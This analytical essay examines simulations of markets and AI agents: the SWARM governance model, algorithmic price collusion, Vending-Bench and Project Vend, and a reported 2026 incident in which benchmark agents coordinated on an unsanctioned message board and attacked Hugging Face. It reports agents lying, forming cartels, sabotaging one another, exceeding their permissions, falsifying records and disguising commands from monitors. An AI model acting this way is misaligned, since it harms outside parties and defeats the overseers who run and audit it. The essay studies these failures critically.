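The strictest rule gave the highest toxicity. The likely reason is that honest agents have an average p of 0.742, which is a toxicity of 0.258. A threshold of 0.20 would freeze the honest agents too, whereas 0.35 spares most of them and catches many of the others. If so, the best threshold depends on the toxicity the programmers gave the honest agents, and a platform whose honest agents had an average toxicity of 0.10 or 0.40 would need a different one.

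Some of the scripts do respond to a rule. *Adaptive adversarial* agents behave well for a while after a freeze and then resume causing harm, and *threshold dancers* try to stay just within the freeze limit. The scenario with threshold dancers had the highest welfare, 354.8, and a toxicity of 0.353. This is a warning that a fixed limit encourages agents to operate just within it, although the simulation can't show how often real agents would discover the limit.

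### The population with 20% honest agents

SWARM's project page reports that populations with only 20% honest agents reach 55% higher welfare than fully honest ones. It calls this the "Purity Paradox" and describes it as a measurement artefact that disappears when ρ is at least 0.5. Above that level, the page reports that honest populations do better by 43%.

The payoff formulas show how such an artefact can arise. With the baseline values, the surplus is 3p − 1, which is positive when p is above 0.33. Subtracting the harm to outsiders gives 5p − 3, which is positive only when p is above 0.60. Every interaction with p between those two values therefore raises measured welfare but does net harm.

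Suppose an honest population has 100 interactions at p = 0.74. The surplus is 122 and the harm is 52, so the net benefit is 70. A mostly dishonest population trades more freely and has 236 interactions at p = 0.60. Its surplus is 189, which is 55% higher, but its harm is also 189, so the net benefit is zero. A welfare measure that ignores harm would rank the mostly dishonest population higher.

At ρ = 0.5, the two parties together bear all of the harm, so measured welfare equals the net benefit. The project reports that the paradox disappears at this same point. It rightly labels the artefact, but readers could easily quote "55% higher welfare" without the rest of the sentence.

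### The collapse threshold

The project page also lists a collapse threshold of 50% adversarial agents, while the description published with SWARM's code places the transition between 37.5% and 50%. In a population of eight, 37.5% is three adversaries and 50% is four, so no share in between is possible.

Two scenarios in Aiersilan and Savitt's study have exactly these shares. One has three adversaries, three honest agents and two opportunists. The other has four adversaries and four honest agents, and it is the only scenario in which they describe a collapse. But the second scenario also adds random audits, and half its adversaries are adaptive, so the comparison can't show that the extra adversary caused the collapse. A proper test would change one agent at a time under the same rules, in a larger population so that each change shifts the shares by less.

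"Collapse" here means that interactions stopped entirely after an early phase of exploitation. Aiersilan and Savitt attribute this to safety mechanisms that shut the system down and locked agents out, so the collapse is partly an effect of the rules. A platform that froze agents for a shorter time, or let a human reverse a freeze, might survive the same share of adversaries.

Despite the collapse, toxicity was 0.308 in this scenario, barely above the baseline of 0.300. The measure averages over accepted interactions, so the epochs after the shutdown do not affect it. A regulator who monitored only toxicity would see almost no sign that the market had stopped.

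### Trials with language models

Aiersilan and Savitt ran several small trials with language-model agents, all using models from 2024.

In the first, agents running on Llama 3.1 8B made 305 proposals, about eight times as many as the scripted agents. Their payoffs were nearly the same, at 0.544 against 0.551, and their average p was 0.752. Aiersilan and Savitt take this as a sign that the measurements carry over to language models. The scoring seems to give similar values per interaction, but total welfare also depends on the number of interactions, so it could be very different with eight times as many proposals. The trial also doesn't show that a tax or a freeze would have the same effect on both kinds of agent.

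In the second trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet received adversarial instructions in 54 episodes. None of 19 statistical comparisons showed a significant change after correction for multiple tests, and Aiersilan and Savitt describe the models' alignment as robust. The trial was too small to support that conclusion. Even if the episodes formed just two groups of 27, a difference would have had to be about one standard deviation or larger to be likely to reach significance after the correction.

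This trial produced another artefact, which Aiersilan and Savitt themselves point out. Agents with explicit safety instructions scored slightly higher on toxicity than the others because the scoring program gave their cautious language lower marks for cooperation.

In the third, GPT-4o Mini rejected about 73 of 80 opportunities to trade in a market with deceptive agents. The paper attributes this to *adverse selection*, in which buyers who can't tell good sellers from bad ones withdraw from the market. That may be right, but a model that turns down most offers in any market would produce the same number. Running the same model in a market without deceptive agents would distinguish the two explanations.

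### Open code and declared limits

Anyone can add the missing comparisons, because SWARM's code is open under the MIT licence. The main experiments ran on a MacBook Air, and the program logs every interaction. Running the strict scenario without its rules would take little work.

Scripted agents also suit one of the study's purposes very well: testing whether a measure can detect a known fault. In another companion experiment, a simulated agent gradually lowered the quality of its work over 579 interactions, cutting its costs by 98%. It still passed the pass-or-fail checks, but the measures based on p detected the decline. Because the researchers planted the fault, this result doesn't depend on how real agents respond to rules, though it does depend on real declines leaving similar traces in the signals.

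Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge most of their study's limits: the agents don't adapt to the rules, the simulation uses a fixed set of fully observable agent types and simplifies how agents accept interactions, and the language-model trials were too small to generalise from. They are less cautious in their conclusion, where they say that strict threshold-based governance often has substantial drawbacks without matching safety benefits.

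They also acknowledge that nobody has calibrated p against human judgements of which interactions were beneficial. They tested other weights for the four signals and found that honest agents always scored far better than adversarial ones. But a freeze rule depends on the scores themselves, not just on their order. With equal weights, the average honest agent has a toxicity of 0.319, which is above the project's warning level of 0.3 and close to the strict scenario's freeze threshold of 0.35. With most of the weight on task progress, the same agent's toxicity is 0.135.

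## Pricing algorithms in simulated and real markets

Simulations of pricing algorithms can be compared with real markets, whereas SWARM's results cannot. Researchers have simulated these algorithms since at least 2008, petrol stations and online shops use them, and competition authorities must decide how to respond to them. The main concern is *algorithmic collusion*, in which sellers' software settles on prices above the competitive level without being told to and without the sellers communicating. Competition law can do little about this because it mostly targets explicit agreements.

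### How the simulated sellers learn

Much of the debate goes back to one simulation in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), in which two sellers of similar products repeatedly set prices at the same time. Each unit costs 1 to make. The competitive benchmark is a price of 1.47, at which neither seller could earn more in that period by changing its own price alone. A monopolist who owned both products would charge 1.92.

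Each seller uses *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning. It keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every price it can charge. The situation is the pair of prices from the previous period. With 15 possible prices, that makes 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate, Q, of the present and future profit from charging that price in that situation. After every period, the seller updates the one cell it has just used:

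new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit just earned + δ × highest Q in the new situation)

The learning rate α is the weight given to the latest experience. If the old estimate is 4, the latest experience implies 5 and α is 0.15, the new estimate is 4.15. The discount factor δ is the value of a profit next period relative to the same profit now.

A seller sometimes picks a price at random, because it would never learn about the other prices if it always charged the one with the highest Q. The probability of a random pick in period t is e^(−βt), which starts at 1 and falls toward 0. With β at 4 × 10⁻⁶, the probability is 67% after 100,000 periods and about 2% after a million.

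### How far prices rose

Calvano and colleagues measured the *profit gain*:

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

Here π is the average profit per seller once learning has finished, π_N is the competitive profit and π_M is the monopoly profit. The average gain was between 70% and 90% for every combination of 100 values of α and 100 values of β. At the setting studied most closely it was 85%, so each seller earned about 44% more than under competition.

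High prices alone don't establish collusion, because the sellers might just have learned badly. Economists call high prices collusive only when a threat of punishment sustains them. To test for such a threat, Calvano and colleagues waited until prices had settled, then forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. The other seller cut its price too, and prices usually climbed back within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the first seller lost more from the cut than it gained. When the sellers gave little weight to future profits (δ of 0.35), so that punishment hardly mattered, the profit gain fell to 16%.

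They then changed the market:

| Change to the market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's cost is a quarter of the other's | 71% |
| Large random shifts in demand | 70% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | Below 60% |

No single change comes close to restoring competition. But Calvano and colleagues tested the changes separately, as they point out, and a real market may have all of them. If the reductions multiplied, a market with four sellers, shifting demand and random entry would keep a gain of about a third. The changes might also interact, which testing them one at a time can't detect.

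### Objections and replies

One objection is that learning takes too long. At the midpoint of the grid, it took 850,000 periods on average, which is about eight years if sellers change prices every five minutes and over 2,300 years if they change them once a day. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before learning ends, and that firms can train software before using it. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms can learn collusive prices much faster in the same market, though only in a subset of runs.

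Training sellers beforehand creates a different problem, because they learn to coordinate with one particular partner. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained sellers with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%. The sellers recovered most of the gain in less than a tenth of the original learning time, but at five minutes a period that would still take months.

The 10,000 combinations of α and β in Calvano and colleagues' grid test whether the result depends on those two parameters, but not whether it depends on other choices about how the sellers learn. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) ran a similar grid in a market where demand changes, and profits again stayed within a band, from 65% to 90% of the best collusive outcome. However, exploration fades to nothing at every point on Calvano and colleagues' grid, and the review *Algorithmic Pricing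 and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that Q-learning sellers that keep exploring enough do not collude at all. It also reports that collusion can depend on whether a seller updates its estimate only for the price it charged or also works out what other prices would have earned. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that the outcome can change substantially when Q-learning sellers are told that lower prices sell more units, as cited by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*.

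The order of moves matters less than the scripted Prisoner's Dilemma players might suggest. The economist Timo Klein had Q-learning sellers take turns instead of moving simultaneously, and they colluded too. But real sellers often neither take turns nor move simultaneously. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, found that online retailers repriced at very different speeds. For the same products, a retailer that repriced daily charged 10% more than the fastest, and those that repriced weekly charged about 30% more.

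Most of these simulations also have an algorithm compete against a copy of itself. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, describes a Q-learning seller competing against a faster learner that uses a neural network instead of a table. The faster learner exploited the slower one, and they did not collude. Fish and colleagues cite den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel among those who argue that firms would hesitate to adopt such algorithms, because training is long and costly and competitors could easily exploit them.

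The deepest disagreement is over whether punishing price cuts helps keep prices high. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites work by Abada and Lambin that attributes the high prices to imperfect exploration, meaning that the sellers never found the profitable price cut. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026), an audit from October, trained 1,024 pairs of sellers and reproduced both the high prices and the punishment. But in 1,023 of the pairs, at least one seller could have earned more by switching strategies.

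The audit's result doesn't contradict the 95% figure, which concerns price cuts lasting one period. A seller who loses by undercutting once may still gain from another strategy. The result is harder to reconcile with another finding by Calvano and colleagues, that both sellers played a best response in about half of the sessions. The size of the missed gains matters more than how often sellers miss them. In the 2020 simulation, missed gains averaged only 0.2% of profit, too little to justify rewriting a seller's software. If the gains in the audit are much larger, better learning algorithms would find them and prices would probably fall.

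### German petrol stations

These results do not establish what happens in a real market. Germany is a good place to study that, because petrol stations there must report every price change to a public authority in real time. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these data in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to study pricing software that became widely available in 2017.

The data don't show which stations use the software, so Assad and colleagues inferred it. Two of them, Clark and Ershov, list four signs of adoption in a 2023 summary, also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*: the number of price changes a day, the speed of response to rivals, and the responses to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each sign, the researchers found the week in which a station's behaviour changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these breaks fell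 within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017.

Stations that adopted pricing software might differ from other stations in ways that affect profit, such as having better managers. To address this, Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's head office may subsidise the software, but its decision to do so shouldn't depend on who manages one particular station.

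On this estimate, adoption raised margins by about 15% on average. Stations with no local competitor saw no increase. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and then by almost 40%. This pattern counts against the innocent explanation that the software just predicts demand better, since better predictions should help a lone station too.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In two-station markets where both stations adopted pricing algorithms, the estimated increase in margins was 28% in Assad and colleagues' 2020 working paper and 38% in the 2021 version. Between the 2021 and final versions, the number of signs used to identify adopters rose from three to four, and the share of stations classified as adopters fell from about 30% to 20%.

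The pattern is also a clear case of interference, so an average effect measured at one adoption rate can't be assumed to hold at a higher one. If stations adopted the software independently of each other, both stations would have it in 4% of two-station markets at 20% adoption and in 64% at 80% adoption. A forecast for 80% adoption based on the average effect at 20% would be far too low.

In the 2021 version of their study, Assad, Clark and colleagues report that margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted pricing algorithms, which suggests learning. But at ten price changes a day, a year contains 3,650 changes, less than half a percent of the 850,000 periods in the simulation. That is too few for the software to have been learning from nothing at the simulated speed, so the study isn't clear confirmation of the simulation. The vendors say their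 algorithms start from historical data.

Stations in markets where every station had adopted pricing algorithms also became more likely to cut prices immediately after a rival did, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This resembles the punishment seen in simulations, but a hand-written rule to match any lower price would produce the same pattern. Part of the finding follows from how adopters were identified, since responding quickly to rivals was one of the criteria.

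The data also do not show which software each station bought. Harrington (2024) notes that stations in Germany widely adopted the product of one company, a2i Systems. If rivals share a supplier, prices could rise because of how the supplier designed its product, without any algorithm learning to collude. Assad and colleagues say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies. The study therefore supports the claim that widespread adoption softened competition, but it does not show whether the mechanism in the simulation was the cause. Determining that would require the software's code or logs.

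Germany has since changed its rules, and stations now raise prices once a day, at midday. Researchers at ZEW Mannheim and the Düsseldorf Institute for Competition Economics (DICE) report that margins rose significantly in the first two weeks, particularly for petrol. The effect of pricing software in 2017 may not hold under the new rule.

### Sellers that run on language models

The objection about time does not apply to language-model agents. In late 2023 and early 2024, Fish and colleagues had GPT-4 set prices for both sellers in Calvano and colleagues' market, in runs of 300 periods. In each period, the model received prices and its own sales from up to 100 previous periods, along with its own earlier notes. It was not given the demand formula or told that its competitor was a language model. Prices still rose above the competitive level.

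How far profits rose depended on the wording of the prompt. Both versions instructed the model to maximise long-run profit. The first added that it should not do anything to undermine profitability, and the second added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Profits came close to the monopoly level with the first prompt and got about 55% of the way there with the second. The extra information in the second prompt was redundant, because agents with the first prompt also answered "yes" when asked whether undercutting would sell more. An operator could write either sentence without considering its effect on profits.

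To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues rewound runs to an earlier period and replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about either avoiding price wars or undercutting. The first raised prices by about 5% of the monopoly markup, and the second lowered them by about as much. This is better evidence than the model's stated reasons because it shows that changing those reasons changes the price. But the method also erased the agent's other notes, and only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original plans mentioned price wars.

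Actual retaliation was mild. When a competitor cut its price by 10 cents, agents given the first prompt cut theirs by an average of about 1 cent in the next period, and by roughly 2 cents in total as the response faded. With the second prompt, the total was about a third of a cent. Responses to large cuts may have been harsher than these averages, which seem weak compared with the price wars in the Q-learning simulation. The agents' expectation of a price war may do more to keep prices high than an actual price war would.

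In a follow-up test in spring 2025, Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 that profit now is always better than profit later, which should weaken collusion because punishment comes later. The average price hardly changed, at 1.685 against 1.689, and the agents wrote about avoiding price wars more often. In February 2026 they gave the first prompt to GPT-5.2. Its average profit was 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, well below GPT-4's with the same prompt. The effect was therefore in the same direction after two years of new models, but smaller. They haven't tried the second prompt on GPT-5.2, so how the wording affects that model is unknown.

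A real market would contain a mixture of prompts. When one GPT-4 seller had the first prompt and its competitor had the second, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the seller with the second prompt charged less and earned more than its competitor. Operators who compared these results might switch to the second prompt, and prices would fall. However, an operator whose competitor uses the first prompt would have a reason to switch only if it then earned more than it does when both use the first prompt. That is difficult when two sellers with the first prompt earn nearly monopoly profits.

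Unlike Q-learning tables, these agents resemble something firms could deploy. Fish and colleagues mention that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace have adopted generative AI pricing tools. But the simulated market is still the stylised one from 2020, mostly with two sellers offering one product each. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), the agents chose quantities of several products and divided the products between them. A test based only on the price of one product could miss this.

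### What competition authorities have drawn from this

Authorities took up algorithmic pricing before most of the evidence existed. Canada's and Britain's competition authorities published papers on it in 2018, and America's Federal Trade Commission held hearings. Their advisers mostly recommended waiting. According to Clark and Ershov, the German Monopolies Commission called for more monitoring in 2018. It suggested that, if evidence of harm appeared, firms in cartel cases might have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed. A British expert panel concluded in 2019 that the law might need to change if further evidence showed algorithms coordinating "of their own accord". The petrol study doesn't quite meet that condition, because it shows higher margins but not what the algorithms did.

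Officials have since put more weight on whether firms understand their software. In May 2026, Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department said that "'The model did it' is not compliance" (quoted by Fish and colleagues). This position doesn't depend on which mechanism is right, so it is easier to defend on the present evidence than a ban on a particular type of algorithm.

The economists Clark and Ershov want authorities to take a census of petrol-pricing software, which would show whether competitors use the same product. They also describe a proposal to prohibit particular pricing rules instead of looking for communication between firms. Calvano and colleagues suggest that agencies demand the algorithms of suspected firms and test them in a simulation of the industry.

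Such a test could easily mislead. If an agency ran one seller's algorithm against a stand-in for the competitor, a colluding algorithm might show little sign of collusion, because sellers with new partners in the 2020 simulation kept only about 20% of the profit gain at first. The agency would also need the competitor's algorithm, as trained in the real market. Looking for retaliation after a forced price cut could mislead too, because the agency would find it in the audited Q-learning pairs, where it didn't remove the incentive to deviate, and in any software that simply matches lower prices. With language models, the agency would also need each seller's exact prompt, notes and model version. Asking the model is no substitute for testing it. In October 2024, ChatGPT told Fish and colleagues that it would not help a seller collude.

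## Language-model agents in simulation and in deployment

Researchers can check simulated pricing algorithms against years of petrol prices. Language-model agents have been running businesses for a much shorter time, so comparisons between simulation and deployment are rougher, and some rest on a single shop or accident. The closest match is a vending business that the testing company Andon Labs has run both in simulation and with real snacks.

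### A vending machine, simulated and real

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. The agent orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and pays daily fees. Each model's score is an average over five runs. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000, while Gemini 3 Pro finished with just under $5,500.

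The real counterpart, Project Vend, began in 2025 as a small shop in the lunchroom of Anthropic's San Francisco office. The first shopkeeper ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its instructions, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, told it to generate profits and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It did some of the work well, finding suppliers of Dutch specialities and setting up a pre-order service, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money*. But it also sold goods below cost and gave discounts, and the shop lost money.

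In the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the shopkeeper ran on newer models, had better tools and opened more machines. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, though Anthropic published the profits only as charts.

| | Vending-Bench 2 | Project Vend |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Many, including Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 3.7, then 4.0 and 4.5 |
| Evidence | Five runs per model | One continuous history |
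| Set-up | Same for every run | Changed along the way |
| Main adversaries | Suppliers | Customers |
| Result | About $7,500 gained in a year by Opus 4.6 | A loss at first, then mostly profitable weeks |

The newer models' contribution to the recovery is hard to isolate because the shopkeeper's tools and instructions changed too. It could now always see what it had paid for an item, which makes selling at a loss easier to avoid. It was also instructed to research prices and delivery times before answering a request, which Anthropic counts among the most effective changes. Simulation is well suited to separating these causes, since researchers could run the old model with the new tools and the new model with the old ones, which nobody did in the office.

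The simulated profits are also a poor guide to real ones. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the company's seven real machines had taken a little over $14,000 in total sales by August 2025. The simulated business earned $8,000 in profit, more than half that amount. The models and probably the periods differ, so the comparison doesn't measure the simulation's error.

Andon Labs has since moved on to larger businesses, including shops and cafes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). For one San Francisco shop, Andon Market, it gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna hired staff successfully but made mistakes in their schedules and placed large unnecessary orders. Early revenue was only $2,000, according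 to Retail Owners Institute's *When an AI agent opens a new store*. The founders think Luna can do each task separately but may lack a strategy. New shops often start slowly, so the early revenue is weak evidence for or against their view.

### Failures that appeared in only one setting

The real shop's strangest failures began with messages from customers. One employee offered to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and the shopkeeper was ready to agree until somebody pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When another employee reported shoplifting, the shopkeeper tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It also announced that an employee had become the business's chief executive, based on a vote for which it had no evidence.

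Agents in the simulation behaved less ethically. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about having a cheaper quote and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that Claude models have lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents run competing businesses.

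The simulated shopkeeper cheated customers over refunds, whereas the real one in the office gave refunds too readily. Anthropic had tried to stop the real shopkeeper's giveaways by adding a second agent as its chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it denied them. Someone who had seen only the simulation would have prepared for a dishonest shopkeeper, and not for customers who could take advantage of a lenient one.

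The simulation may still have been right about the models it tested. Those models were mostly newer than the ones in the office, and they had instructions to do whatever it took to maximise their bank balance. Anderson reports that Anthropic traced the aggressive conduct to training for business tasks and for resisting adversarial agents, and removed this training for Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception or power-seeking in that model, although it still formed some price cartels and made less money. The old tactics returned with Fable 5. A finding about how Claude runs a shop may therefore not hold for the next version.

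Agents may also treat customers worse because the customers are simulated. On an Andon Labs slide reproduced in AI Engineer (2026), Fable 5 reasons that it could skip a payment because the customers are part of the simulation. AI Engineer reports that Lukas Petersson, the company's co-founder, gave this kind of ambiguity as a reason for testing agents in real businesses. If an agent refuses refunds because the customers are simulated, the refusals are weak evidence of how it would treat a person.

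### Simulated and human customers

Vending-Bench 2 includes adversarial suppliers, but the real shopkeeper's adversaries were customers who had time to keep trying. Persistence alone can produce a large gap between simulated and human users. Suppose each request for an unjustified discount has an independent 2% chance of success. A simulated customer might ask only once, but an employee who enjoys the challenge and asks 50 times has a 64% chance of getting the discount at least once, and can then tell everyone else what worked.

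The shopkeeper's trial in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom shows how much the choice of customers matters. Anthropic gave the shopkeeper to the paper's reporters to test in an environment the company didn't control. It started with $1,000 and, according to Futurism, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. The reporters were looking for weaknesses, so they were probably more hostile than ordinary customers. The customers in Anthropic's own office may have been too, since many employees were deliberately testing the system.

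Human customers can also make an agent look better than it is by correcting its mistakes. Employees told the shopkeeper about the onion law and that it had no authority to hire anyone. A simulated customer that never interferes would miss both the temptation and the correction, so the direction of the error depends on which is more common. That direction can also change over time. Anthropic believes that the shop's finances improved partly because employees grew tired of pressing for deals, whereas a simulated customer doesn't lose interest unless it is programmed to.

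A direct test would give the same agent the same requests, once from language-model customers and once from people. If the agent granted unjustified discounts in 5% of conversations with simulated customers and 15% of those with people, the researchers would need about 140 conversations of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is affordable. They should let the people choose their own words and try again after a refusal, because a person reading from a script is close to a simulated user.

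### Markets and platforms made of agents

Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes an Arena test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email each other under pseudonyms. The models began to coordinate prices after learning that their machines would compete on a busy street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

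Unlike the Q-learning sellers and the GPT-4 sellers, these agents can make explicit agreements, which competition law already targets. How often they do so is less clear. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, which is compatible with a true rate from 43% to 95%. Project Vend provides no evidence either way, because its shopkeeper had no rival agents to collude with. Testing for collusion outside a simulation would require several agents with real goods and separate owners, and a way to stop them before they broke the law.

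Other simulations of groups produced conflict rather than collusion. Anderson describes an experiment in which Anthropic put agents into a shared codebase and told them to convert it to different programming languages. They tried to shut each other down, and some escalated to sabotage. Agents have also built shared platforms that nobody planned. On one of these, the message board in the Hugging Face incident described below, most of the agents cooperated, although they still got in each other's way. The incentives explain much of the contrast. Two agents can't both convert a codebase to their own language, but hundreds of agents facing the same scoring program all gain if one of them finds a way around it.

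How much coordination appears to help also depends on the outcome measure. Anthropic found that swarms of agents discovered about as many software vulnerabilities as agents working separately, after adjusting for the amount of text they generated. In the Hugging Face incident, however, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Anderson's explanation is that separate agents can each find a flaw in one piece of code, whereas a real attack benefits more from combining discoveries and acting in parallel.

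### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a given weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data known as a flag. The company launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of these agents later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

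The agents were taking a test and had no customers, so this was not deployment in the usual sense, but both the victim and the computers they broke into were real.

Impossible tasks seem to have started the incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved.

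The agents quickly worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they had read the benchmark's published description and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack did not raise the agents' scores.

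The agents influenced each other strongly. One recognised that it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems and paused, then continued after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Others read the board and refused to take part. Agents split similarly in the DeepMind experiment, where a method of cheating spread through a shared library.

### Did anybody see it coming?

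*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues, warned in general terms that agents acting together might acquire harmful abilities or aims that none of them has alone. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* described rogue swarms arising from misaligned objectives.

Developers' tests hardly reflected these warnings. In system cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, Anderson finds only two sets of evaluations involving several agents: Vending-Bench Arena and some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5. Even the best single-agent test could have revealed that a model cheats on impossible tasks, but not what happens when one cheating agent finds another's notes.

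Even specialists who knew about the risk didn't foresee the form it took. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, lists five things she had wrong at the start. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, or that one had created several helpers. She had expected them to be stealing answers. She had not expected agents to risk failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, or to put so much work into falsifying records of their actions.

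Research on simulated groups gave mixed guidance. Anderson cites Shen and colleagues, who found that organisations of AI agents often behave less ethically than a single agent running on the same model, which is consistent with the incident. He also cites Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), who studied how misaligned ideas spread between agents and found the risk easy to mitigate at present. The incident doesn't contradict this finding, because nobody was applying their mitigations. But Anderson suggests that realistic spread may be hard to simulate, since researchers would have to invent the ideas that agents would come up with themselves.

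To anticipate the incident, a simulation would have needed to combine several unusual conditions. OpenAI reports that the agents mainly responsible used very large amounts of reasoning, and it suspects that their habit of communicating came from training that allowed them to work together. The agents also needed tasks they couldn't solve and a service they all shared. These factors probably interact, so a test that varied one and left the others at ordinary values might have found nothing.

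OpenAI's own records would have been a better guide than any simulation. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent first wrote a note to others on 12 May, during a training run. Later that month, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led staff to an earlier ExploitGym run in which agents were already using an improvised board, and the staff on call advised against stopping it, seeing no need. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed signals. By late June, agents were clearly communicating, and the open questions were how many would do so and what they would attempt.

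### What an incident can show

One incident is enough to refute the claim that agents can't coordinate unless their developer gives them a way to communicate. The behaviour also isn't limited to one company's model. Anderson reports that the UK's AI Security Institute saw instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinate across test runs through public code repositories.

Estimating how often a failure occurs requires knowing how many times it could have occurred. If "tens of thousands" of agents means anything from 20,000 to 99,000, between 1% and 6% of them communicated on the board. That rate describes a single set of experiments, in which agents influenced each other. The share of such sets that would produce a similar incident is far less certain. One incident in 20 comparable sets would be compatible with a true rate of 0.1% to 25%, and one in 1,000 with 0.003% to 0.6%. OpenAI hasn't published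 how many comparable sets it has run. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to search training data to find how often similar incidents occurred.

The missing numbers also make it hard to compare models. An internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%. These shares don't establish that the research model is more dangerous, because METR's report does not give the number of agents launched on each model. If OpenAI launched 19 times as many agents on the research model, agents on the two models were equally likely to take part.

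Public incidents are a biased sample, because a failure with an outside victim is more likely to become public than one that stays inside a laboratory. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring flagged the activity that led OpenAI to the cause. In May, agents in an unrelated OpenAI workload had used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face, but OpenAI described this publicly only as part of its investigation of the July attack.

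The developer also controls much of what outsiders learn. OpenAI set the dates that METR could investigate, and these excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, and it limited quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR states that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also admits that it kept in mind the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. The headline of Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, refers to what the company still hasn't disclosed. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called for access on the scale of a transport accident investigation.

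Even with full access, the record would be hard to analyse. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, to analyse most of the material. METR noticed errors in the model's analysis but no lies, and is not confident that it would have detected lies. Agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts, though only in small experiments that were easy to spot.

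OpenAI had also switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber requests, to measure the models' full abilities. The agents lacked the system prompts and automatic reviews that OpenAI uses in its products, and nobody was monitoring their reasoning. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, and found that this tendency can fall by a factor of more than 100 with ChatGPT's production software and prompt. This is good evidence that the July rates don't apply to ChatGPT, but it comes from OpenAI itself, and "can fall" describes a favourable case rather than an average.

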